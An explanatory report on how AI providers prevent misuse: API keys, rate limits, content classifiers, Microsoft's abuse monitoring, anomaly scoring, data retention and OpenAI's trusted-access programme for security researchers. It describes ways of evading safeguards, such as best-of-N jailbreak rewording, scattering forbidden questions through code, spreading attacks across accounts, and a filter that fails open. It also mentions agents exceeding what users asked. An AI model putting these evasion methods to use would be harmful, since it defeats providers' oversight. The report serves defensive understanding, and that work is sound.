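# How providers of AI services guard against misuse: access controls, monitoring for abnormal use, and work with cybersecurity authorities

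## How an AI service is reached and where its provider can step in

The companies that build the largest AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep them in data centres and let customers use them over the internet. A company that does this is called the model's provider. A customer sends text to the provider's machines, which run the model on it and send back the answer. Because every use passes through these machines, the provider can monitor, slow down or refuse it. Providers try to do so when somebody wants help with hacking, fraud or espionage, or wants to copy the model itself.

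Providers of AI services rely on three safeguards against misuse. Access controls determine who may use which model, and how much. Monitoring for abnormal use combines abuse monitoring and anomaly detection. Abuse monitoring looks for forbidden use in the content of exchanges and in patterns across time and accounts, while anomaly detection flags activity that is unusual for a user or for users in general. Providers also work with cybersecurity authorities, telling public agencies about attackers they have found and acting on what the agencies report in return.

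Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, and its refusals depend only on the text of the conversation. The safeguards in this report operate outside the model, and a provider can tighten them for a single customer without retraining anything. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating training as one layer and real-time detection, action against accounts and longer-term monitoring as others.

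### One request, from program to bill

Suppose a small insurance firm has written a program that sends claim letters to a model and gets summaries back.

The firm first opens an account, and the provider can see an email address, a means of payment and roughly where the person is connecting from. The provider may also run a know-your-customer check to verify the customer's identity and sometimes their purpose. It can turn the firm away or close the account later. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists signing up from an unsupported location and repeatedly breaking the usage policy among the grounds for a ban.

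The program then needs a credential called an API key, a secret string that lets it use the model through the application programming interface (API), the channel for programs rather than people. Use is charged to the key's owner. Somebody using a chat app has a session token instead, a temporary credential that keeps them logged in. Both work for whoever holds them. The provider can see that a key is valid and which organisation it belongs to, but not who is using it. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the login-system company Okta, explains that attackers want these secrets because reusing a stolen one often lets them skip the login altogether. The provider can cancel the credential. OpenAI's *API Overview* says that a revoked key stops working within a few seconds, and that customers can use short-lived access tokens instead of keys, which leaves a thief less time.

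Authentication checks that users are who they say they are, and authorisation determines what they may then do. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer who has verified their identity, and even one who has entered the ordinary level of OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security work, still needs separate approval to use the specialist model. Naming that model in a request doesn't give access to it. A stolen key tends to pass both tests, since the thief gets the owner's permissions.

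Providers also limit the volume of use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* caps monthly spending at $500 in the lowest standard tier and $200,000 in the highest, and allows an organisation between 4,000 and 13,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2, depending on its tier. New organisations may start with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. A ramp limit also restricts how fast use can grow. Each minute an organisation can go one step above its recent peak, and requests beyond that may fail. The provider can enforce all these limits by counting use, without looking at the content. A ramp limit should slow a thief who finds the key to a little-used account, but the thief can still increase use by one step a minute.

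The provider then examines the text itself, usually with a classifier, a model that sorts text or activity into classes such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic uses versions of Claude for this and can run several at once, each to detect a particular harm. If one flags a possible attempt to write malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model.

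The model then writes its answer or declines to. Refusal training takes effect at this point, and the provider can still withhold whatever the model produces. OpenAI may hold back an entire answer that would normally appear word by word while it runs another check. If the answer fails, the user gets none of it. These checks also make honest users wait longer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

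After responding to a request, the provider logs the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, answers and the classifiers' results. Some customers with confidential data get approval for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs. The provider can still check each request as it is processed but can't review it later, which makes it harder to detect attacks that only show across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required 30 days of retention by default for its most capable models. Its staff can't ordinarily read the stored conversations, but a small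 group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged them. A tamper-proof log records each time they do so.

Many regulated companies found even that hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud storage, and Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. The alerts go to the customer's staff. This helps a bank whose key has leaked, but it would also help a dishonest customer, so the safeguard depends a good deal on which customers Anthropic admits. Eligible customers can meanwhile use the models with zero data retention, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to all their traffic.

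The last step is billing, in which the provider counts the tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and charges the key's owner, even if someone else used the key. The provider can see a sudden jump in usage even if it has kept none of the content, and it can pause the service once spending reaches the cap.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google's and Amazon's cloud platforms. Ansari found usage metering, account identification, access control, output filtering and rate limits in commercial use at all four, along with at least partial procedures for suspending access. Ansari's rating of "currently deployable" means that the technology is in production, not that it stops a capable opponent.

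### The routes to a model

The insurance firm used the direct API, which is only one of the ways to reach an AI service. A provider knows most about people who use its own chat app. It holds the account of the person typing, usually keeps the conversation, and can end the session. On the direct API, it knows which organisation pays, but the traffic comes from a program that any number of people may be using.

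Say the firm now turns its summariser into a product and sells it to a thousand brokers. The provider still has one customer and may see only one key. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks developers to attach a safety identifier to each request, a scrambled code that stands for the same end user every time without revealing a name. The identifier is optional, but it lets OpenAI cut off a single broker who is trying to write malware, when it might otherwise suspend the whole firm. If the blocked broker signs up with the firm again under a new name, OpenAI has no obvious way to know, so it depends on the firm's own controls. OpenAI recommends that developers make users log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces the risk further.

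When a model is offered on a cloud company's platform, the cloud company largely takes over the developer's work of guarding against misuse. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer can't enter, so the developer has no access to prompts, answers or logs. Many companies chose Bedrock for that reason. When Claude Fable 5 arrived there in June 2026, customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported sharp criticism of the requirement, including from a German practitioner who called it a deal breaker. AWS now keeps Fable 5 traffic itself for up to 30 days, according to the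 European cloud edition of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Its staff may review what the classifiers flag, and it shares none of the stored material with the developer.

It is less clear where retained data is held on Google's platform. Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. These statements could both be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the data inside Google's cloud, and Google Cloud does mention automated tools run by model developers as well as by Google. One of the two pages could also be out of date. In either case, a model developer looking for one attacker across several clouds can't assume that it holds all the records.

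A provider sees least of its users when they come through a reseller, an intermediary that sells access with or without the provider's permission. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes unauthorised sellers offering 70% to 90% off the usual subscription price, using fake sign-ups and hijacked accounts. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes one such service, which advertised cheap access to Claude paid for with the free credits that AWS gives new accounts. The provider can see only the accounts the seller controls, not who the buyers are, while the seller can read every prompt.

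These controls don't apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A person who runs such a model on their own machine needs no account, and no provider can check, log or cut off the answers. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but Ansari points to research showing that further training can disable it.

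### Misuse, stolen credentials and attacks on the provider

The right response to misuse depends on who is responsible. In the simplest case, a customer misuses the model through their own account, for example to write phishing emails. The content of the requests is often the best evidence, and the provider can refuse them and then ban the customer.

When an outsider uses a customer's credentials, banning the account would punish the victim. The provider needs to cancel the stolen key or session and warn its owner. The content of requests may do little to reveal the theft, since many thieves just want free use of an expensive model and ask it ordinary things. A change in behaviour, such as a burst of activity from a normally quiet account, is a better clue. Anthropic says such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, and gives this as its reason for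 keeping logs. The customer bears the losses, which can be large. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes intruders who take over a cloud account and sell its model access to others while the account holder pays.

An attacker may also target the provider's own systems, perhaps to steal model weights, customer records or an unreleased model. Classifiers and account bans are of little use here, because the intruder may never send a request through the API. The provider has to rely on the defenses any company needs against intruders: well-guarded staff accounts, separated networks and careful suppliers.

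A single case can involve both theft from a customer and misuse of the service. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist, a politically motivated hacker, who used a customer's stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims.

### The public agencies

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer crime and foreign intrusions. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, protects military and classified systems and publishes warnings about foreign hackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations and helps them respond to serious incidents. The European Union Agency for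 Cybersecurity (ENISA) supports the member states, whose national response teams handle most incidents.

A provider can ban an account, but it can't arrest anyone or clean an infected computer, so it has reason to pass on what it learns. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists sharing with governments, partner companies and the public "when relevant" as the last step of its investigations, so Anthropic decides when to share. Sometimes an agency helps mainly by reaching people the provider can't. In September 2026, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, published *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access*, which relayed a warning about malware that copies login sessions from users' own computers, where Anthropic has no safeguards.

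## Microsoft's abuse monitoring, step by step

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses through Azure, its cloud platform, and runs them on its own machines. Since Microsoft doesn't give OpenAI access to customers' prompts or answers, it has to look for abuse itself. Microsoft has publicly described how it does this, from checking a single message to suspending an account. In October 2025 it expanded its description of data handling to cover other developers' models that it hosts in the same way, but the monitoring stages have stayed the same.

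The system looks for recurring behaviour. A customer who asks once for something forbidden will probably just have the request blocked.

### From one message to a suspended account

Microsoft begins by running classifiers over each prompt and answer. *Content filtering overview* lists four main categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity (safe, low, medium and high). Optional classifiers look for jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training) and for copyrighted text or code. None of the four main categories covers hacking or fraud, so a politely worded request for malware could be rated safe unless the jailbreak classifier or some check outside the filter catches it.

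Microsoft uses the results immediately to filter the exchange. If a prompt exceeds the severity threshold, the customer gets an error instead of an answer. If an answer turns harmful partway through, the service stops sending it. Customers can adjust the thresholds, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter partly or fully off. When the filter is down or too slow, the model answers anyway, apparently because Microsoft prefers an occasional unfiltered answer to an outage. The customer can find out only by checking the response for an error message.

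The monitoring system then scores the customer's pattern of use. According to Microsoft, the score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the behaviour looks intentional, and how the pattern is changing over time. Repeated jailbreak attempts count as a sign of intent.

In a hypothetical example, a publisher of crime novels sends 2,000 chapters a month, and the classifiers mark 300 of them as medium-severity violence, about as many as the month before. Another customer sends 60 prompts in one evening, and 40 of them are slight rewordings of a request that the filter has already blocked. The publisher has far more flagged messages, but the other customer should get the higher score, because rewording a blocked request 40 times is rarely accidental.

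*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends measuring this directly by comparing the meaning of new prompts with that of earlier ones the system refused. It also recommends tracking sudden shifts in a session's purpose, such as from ordinary questions to running code or opening sensitive data. Both signals can mislead, because honest users may also reword harmless requests that were refused, and many programmers ask a few questions before running code.

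Microsoft next reviews a sample of the flagged material. An AI model does this by default, a practice that Microsoft added to its documentation in November 2024. The model checks the monitoring system's analysis against the prompts and answers, which the system doesn't store for this purpose. An employee may review the material when the automated review's confidence level is too low or the automated review isn't available. The employee has to use a specially secured workstation, get a team manager's approval, and retrieve individual requests by ID. For models that customers run in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too.

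If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. Except in severe or recurring cases, the customer typically gets a chance to explain or stop the behaviour. Microsoft may suspend or end the access of a customer who does neither.

The customer often needs to find out which of its own users is responsible. Qiyang (2024), in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, announced a dashboard for this purpose. It gives each end user an abuse score between 0 and 1 and charts how the score changes. The insurance firm with a thousand brokers could use it to find the one who keeps triggering the filter, if the firm attaches a user identifier to each request and connects its own database to store the results. Microsoft advises customers to check the score against other evidence before they slow down or suspend anyone.

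### How anomaly scoring works

Microsoft's description gives no weights or thresholds for its abuse score. The security company CrowdStrike has published much more about a similar system, which looks for people who misuse its own product, Falcon, which businesses use to protect their computers. An intruder with a customer's login can switch off the customer's alarms, which can look like ordinary administration. CrowdStrike used to rely on rules, such as an alert for any login from a non-standard browser, but most of the resulting alerts were false.

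*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. CrowdStrike had too few known cases of abuse to train an ordinary classifier, so it used unsupervised detection, which looks for unusual events and needs no labelled examples.

The system first learns each user's habits. For an attribute of the user's device, such as the browser, it estimates how likely that attribute is for that user:

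P = (the user's past events with this attribute + α) / (all the user's past events + 1)

The small number α depends on how often something new has appeared in the user's events, and it keeps P from being zero. Suppose a user has 199 past events, all in Chrome. Another Chrome event then gets a probability of at least 0.995, while a first event in Firefox gets at most 0.005. The system adds information about the internet address, the customer's company, any open security investigation and what the user did in the product. It considers only actions that an intruder might want to take, such as dismissing an alarm.

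An algorithm called an isolation forest then looks for unusual events. It picks a feature at random, splits the events into two groups at a random value of that feature, and keeps splitting the groups in the same way. Unusual events have fewer close neighbours than ordinary ones, so they take fewer splits to separate from the rest and get higher anomaly scores. CrowdStrike chooses what share of events to treat as anomalous and discards the others. In its historical data, the most unusual 20% of events included every known case of abuse, but the most unusual 2.5% included only about 40% of those cases.

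Many unusual events are harmless. For example, an employee might get a high anomaly score for connecting through a rare company VPN (a private network link). CrowdStrike therefore asked its investigators to grade risk factors on a scale from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad". They graded the creation of a new user as slightly bad, a suspicious VPN as very bad, and a link to a known threat actor (a person or group that deliberately attacks systems) as extremely bad. The worst factor present affects the score most. Lesser factors add a little, and each repetition of a factor adds less than the one before, so many minor oddities shouldn't outweigh one serious sign.

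The final score combines the grades with the anomaly score:

R = N / (1 + w(1 − A))

N is a weighted total of all the scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A is the anomaly score, and w is a weight that CrowdStrike tunes. The final score equals N when an event is as unusual as possible (A is 1), and it shrinks for more ordinary events because the divisor grows. For example, if w were 1, an event with an N of 0.8 would score 0.8 if A is 1 but 0.5 if A is 0.4. Investigators receive only the highest-scoring events, and CrowdStrike sets the cut-off according to how many they can handle. Each alert lists the factors behind it so that investigators know where to start.

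Drew and colleagues report that this approach is ten times as effective as the rules at finding abuse. The figure comes from replaying 28 known cases. At the chosen cut-off, the new system caught about 11 of them (39%) and missed about 17, while the rules caught about one (4%). With so few cases, the ratio is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the rules' 4% runs from 1% to 18%. CrowdStrike also tuned the system's weights on the same data, which tends to inflate the result.

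A five-month trial on live data is better evidence. Investigators reviewed 173 of the new system's alerts and found 23 cases of real abuse (13.3%), so about six in seven of the alerts were false. They also reviewed 1,925 alerts from the rules and found 71 cases (3.7%). The new alerts were therefore about three and a half times as likely to be right. This gain is smaller than the headline figure but still useful, especially since the most serious rule-based alerts had missed 19 of the 23 cases the new system found.

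An AI provider could use much the same method, with internet addresses, volumes of use and types of request as the features. Comparing users' activity with their own past activity works well for detecting stolen accounts, but less well for accounts opened to commit fraud, which have no history of legitimate use. For these, the provider has to compare the activity with that of other accounts or examine the content of the requests.

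### Blocking an exchange or reviewing it later

Microsoft's content filter acts while the customer waits for an answer, so it can prevent harm, but it has to be fast and use little enough computing power to run on every exchange. Pattern scoring and human review can come later and take in weeks of use, but by then the customer already has the answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of live checks. For higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. If these resemble patterns that precede harmful content, OpenAI pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then resumes or ends it. A fast classifier also checks every conversation for biological and cybersecurity topics. A slower model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety policy, examines only what the fast classifier flags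 and blocks high-risk answers.

An attacker can get around live checks by splitting an attack into steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI expects people to spread such steps over different sessions, accounts and products, so it also assesses accounts as a whole. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. It can respond by monitoring the account more closely, having the model refuse more of its security requests, or inviting the user to apply for trusted access. It can also suspend or ban the account.

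OpenAI has another system that looks for agents going beyond what their users asked for. It runs alongside the agent without delaying its work, which places it between a live block and a later review. It can pause a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harm may occur before it does. Some API requests also have no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI can still raise an alert about one of these requests, but it can't connect them into a single history or automatically pause the conversation. A monitor for misuse would have the same difficulty with an attack spread over many such requests.

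Providers publish some error rates for live checks, mostly from tests. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers (testers who act as attackers) used in six new biological tasks. OpenAI called this an early result. The figure is hard to judge without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flagged everything would catch 100%.

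*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Anthropic's live classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system examined the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers exploited this by scattering a forbidden question through computer code and asking the model to reassemble it, or by having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. The researchers switched to a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Red-teamers then found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, about half the rate for the older design (13 in 695,000).

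The new classifier took about 50% more computing power to run, so the researchers put a less demanding one in front of it. In one version, this first classifier screened all traffic and passed on about 10%. In the final version, the first stage was a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations. It sent anything suspicious to a second stage that combined a probe with a separate language model. This system used less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, down from 0.38% for the earlier system. Nearly all real traffic is presumably harmless, so the false alarm rate was at most roughly 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no red-teamer found a single technique that reliably produced highly detailed answers to all the test questions.

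Cybersecurity is harder to police in this way, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at the AI company Reflection AI and trained on over a million labelled segments of agents' work. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. It reduced the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users and one extra graphics processor. But the researchers set it to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions. A provider that blocked that many would soon lose customers, so a probe with this setting makes more sense as a first stage that selects work for a closer check.

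### Rare abuse and false flags

Small error rates add up over many messages. If a live check wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages at random, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless messages a month has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once in that month. In practice, false flags aren't random, and most customers will get none while a few who write about sensitive subjects get many. Still, a provider that suspended people after a single flag would suspend many honest customers, which is a good reason for Microsoft to score repeated behaviour.

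The problem is worse because abuse is rare. In an invented example, a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive, a base rate of 0.01%. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore finds 950 abusers but also flags about 100,000 honest accounts. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is right, even though the detector's error rates are low, because honest accounts outnumber abusive ones by about 10,000 to 1.

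Now the provider runs a second check on the flagged accounts, one that catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. If the two checks' errors are independent, 855 of the 950 abusers and about 1,000 honest accounts remain flagged. Nearly half of the flagged accounts now belong to abusers, but the two checks have missed 145 abusers, 50 at the first and 95 at the second.

The result depends heavily on that independence. Suppose about 10,000 of the wrongly flagged accounts belong to security researchers, and both checks misclassify their code as an attack. The second check then flags all 10,000 again, plus 1% of the other 90,000, so about 10,900 honest accounts remain flagged. If both checks wrongly flag exactly the same people, the second check clears no honest customers. The second check does lose slightly fewer abusers in that case, because those the first check misses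 are among the 100 that the second would have missed anyway.

| Stage | Abusive accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Both checks, independent mistakes | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |
| Both checks, a tenth of false flags shared | 855 | about 10,900 | 7% |
| Both checks, identical mistakes | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |

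Providers therefore have good reason to build checks that fail in different ways. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate language models seem to detect different signs of harm, and that combining them works better than using either alone.

Microsoft's AI reviewer reads the same prompts that its classifiers have flagged, so it may repeat some of their errors, though a more capable model should also correct some. A human reviewer can consider facts that aren't in the prompts. For example, if no classifier could settle a case from the prompts, the customer might clear it up by replying to Microsoft's email with a contract for a penetration test, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems.

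Even with two independent checks, banning every flagged account in the example would shut out more honest customers than abusers. Slowing an account down or asking its owner for an explanation is easier to justify on such evidence. The second check also makes human review practical, since a team might review 1,855 accounts but could hardly review 100,000. This arithmetic doesn't cover an abuser who spreads the work over thousands of ordinary-looking accounts.

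### Confidential data and how long providers keep it

Mistaken flags are also a privacy problem. Microsoft's human reviewers can read only what the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern, but if most flags are mistaken, most of what they read comes from customers who have done nothing wrong. A hospital's prompts may contain patients' records, and a law firm's may contain its clients' secrets. Microsoft accepts that some customers don't want it to store and read such material, or conclude that they have no right to allow this.

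Microsoft offers modified abuse monitoring to customers it approves. It stops storing their prompts and answers for human review, and its employees no longer read them. A customer can confirm this in its Azure settings, where "ContentLogging" is set to "false". AI models may still check prompts and answers as they pass through. If these automated checks find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access, or ask it to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of further limits.

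Microsoft offers this arrangement only to customers that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme, and it may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. A small clinic with very sensitive data could easily fail to qualify. But if anyone could choose the arrangement, it would appeal most to the people Microsoft is trying to catch.

Microsoft says detection "may be less accurate" without human review. Microsoft may miss abuse that a person would have recognised, or suspect an honest customer whom a person would have cleared. Customers with modified monitoring gain confidentiality but take on more of the work of proving that a flag was false, and Microsoft tells them to be ready to respond to its notices to avoid an interruption.

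Other providers offer similar choices. Ansari found that OpenAI has a modified form of monitoring that leaves customers' content out of its logs. Zero data retention also turns off the setting that stores a model's responses for later use. OpenAI still monitors for misbehaving agents under zero data retention, but it can't always give those customers a detailed explanation when it pauses or ends a conversation. Google's cloud platform has a standard monitoring tier of 90 days and a 60-day tier for certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. OpenAI's default is up to 30 days. Microsoft's page on data and privacy explains where the company stores prompts for human review, but not for how many days.

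How long a provider keeps logs limits what a later review can find. If an attacker tries one variation of a forbidden request each week, a provider with 30 days of logs has about four attempts to compare, while one with 90 days has about twelve. Longer logs also let investigators review a group's earlier activity once they have identified it. But they leave more confidential text in storage, which an intruder might steal or a court might order the provider to hand over. A provider could reduce this conflict by deleting the text and keeping only the classifiers' scores for longer, but a reviewer would then have little way to tell whether an old flag was right.

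## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: more capability for verified users

Security researchers write attack code as part of legitimate work, so automated checks easily mistake them for attackers. OpenAI tries to reduce these mistakes by checking the person as well as the prompt. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and is now called Daybreak. Customers who prove their identity and the nature of their security work get fewer refusals, and some get access to models that the public can't use.

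### The dual-use problem

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", meaning flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system. The code's developer needs a list of these flaws to repair them, but an intruder could use the same list to get in. The word "my" doesn't show which of them is asking, because anyone can download open-source code and call it their own.

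A dual-use request can serve defence or attack, depending on who asks and why. Even a very good classifier can't distinguish between two users who send identical text, so a provider that looks only at the text has to help both or block both. Some requests reveal a bad purpose, such as a request to steal somebody's password, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse those. For dual-use requests, OpenAI needs information from outside the conversation.

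Defenders also make requests that look more suspicious than asking for a list of flaws. A security team may need an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to prove that the flaw is serious or to confirm that a repair has worked. When OpenAI launched the programme, it acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had long hindered good-faith work.

### From the pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI launched the pilot on 5 February 2026, together with a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who verified their identity had fewer security questions blocked. OpenAI also invited a small number of organisations to use more permissive models, and set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws.

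In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Only users in the highest tiers could use it. In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2026) noted that individuals verified themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. He also found the announcement difficult to follow, and the names and tiers have changed several times since.

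GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. OpenAI introduced the wider Daybreak initiative the same month, according to The Hacker News (2026).

OpenAI introduced the current two tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer restrictions on defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new specialist model at the time, outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it was based on, at some tasks, such as turning known flaws into working exploits. It did worse on an open-ended test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

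OpenAI then became more cautious about its general models. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level under the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The rating means Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work with Astra to a small group of testers and said Daybreak Blue would follow.

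That has happened only in part. OpenAI's access rules at the end of November 2026 were as follows.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
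| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

On the two newest general models, then, Blue members get the same safeguards as the public. If GPT-6.2 Astra refuses a Blue member's request, the member has to switch to an older model such as GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newest model, with its safeguards off, solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber test in all 12 runs, which makes OpenAI's caution easier to understand.

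The model in the last row of the table is the most restricted. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced it on 5 November as a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set.

### One request, different answers

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the tiers respond to the same prompts. In the first example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in a popular web tool, with instructions. By default, GPT-5.5 either shows a warning that the chat may pose a security risk or declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a system has the vulnerable version. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration.

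The user then asks to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 now declines even for the verified user, and suggests ways to check systems the user owns without attacking them. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool and tests it successfully on a practice system. Neither prompt contains evidence that the user has permission to attack anything. The responses differ because of what OpenAI has established about the account, so a mistake in verification would affect every later answer.

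OpenAI measured the gap in August with an internal set of advanced requests, for example on how to bypass a login or combine several flaws into one attack. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Blue made so little difference here because it mainly relaxes the checks around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to decline most of these requests, and OpenAI had to train another model to change that. But the test covers only work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with analysing malware or responding to a break-in, which is what the tier is for.

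### What members prove and what they may do

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, secure their account with a hardware key and pass an identity check. For an organisation, an administrator must apply. OpenAI says it may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and planned defensive work. It also considers how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Governments have a separate application route.

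Red is for businesses and other organisations, though a few individuals have it as an exception. It requires separate approval and stronger verification. An organisation that wants GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval, and can reach the model through the API only from internet addresses it has registered in advance. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee access to Red or GPT-6 Cyber.

Blue covers work such as sorting reported flaws by urgency, analysing malware and checking repairs. Red adds authorised penetration tests and exploit development. After approval, an administrator must still turn access on for particular employees or projects, and on most newer models the user must also select it for the request. A company can therefore reduce refusals for its security team while keeping the standard safeguards for other staff.

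Some activity stays forbidden for everyone. In May, OpenAI said that its safeguards would still block verified users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. Its Cyber Abuse Policy also forbids dual-use work done without the system owner's permission or beyond what the owner has permitted. A permitted penetration test therefore becomes forbidden once the client's permission expires.

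That rule is difficult to enforce. In another of OpenAI's comparisons, a user asks for a tool that gets around a Mac's protections and reads the cookies saved by a web browser. GPT-5.6 Cyber provides it, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without Blue, refuse. Those cookies can include session tokens, so both thieves and security testers could use the tool. Whether a Red member breaks the ban on stealing credentials depends partly on what they do with the answer, which OpenAI may not see.

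### Hardware keys and the attack they stop

An identity check does little good if someone else can log in to the verified account, and attackers have more to gain from a verified account than from an ordinary one. OpenAI therefore requires members to use phishing-resistant login, which is meant to protect the account even if the user falls for a fake login page.

A password offers no such protection, because the fake page can collect it and use it on the real site. A one-time code sent by text message helps only a little, since an attacker can pass it on within seconds. A passkey never sends a reusable secret. When a user registers one, the device creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key and gives OpenAI the public key. At each login, OpenAI sends a new random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public key. The browser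 will use the passkey only on the website it was created for, so a lookalike site at a different address can't get a signature that would work on the real one.

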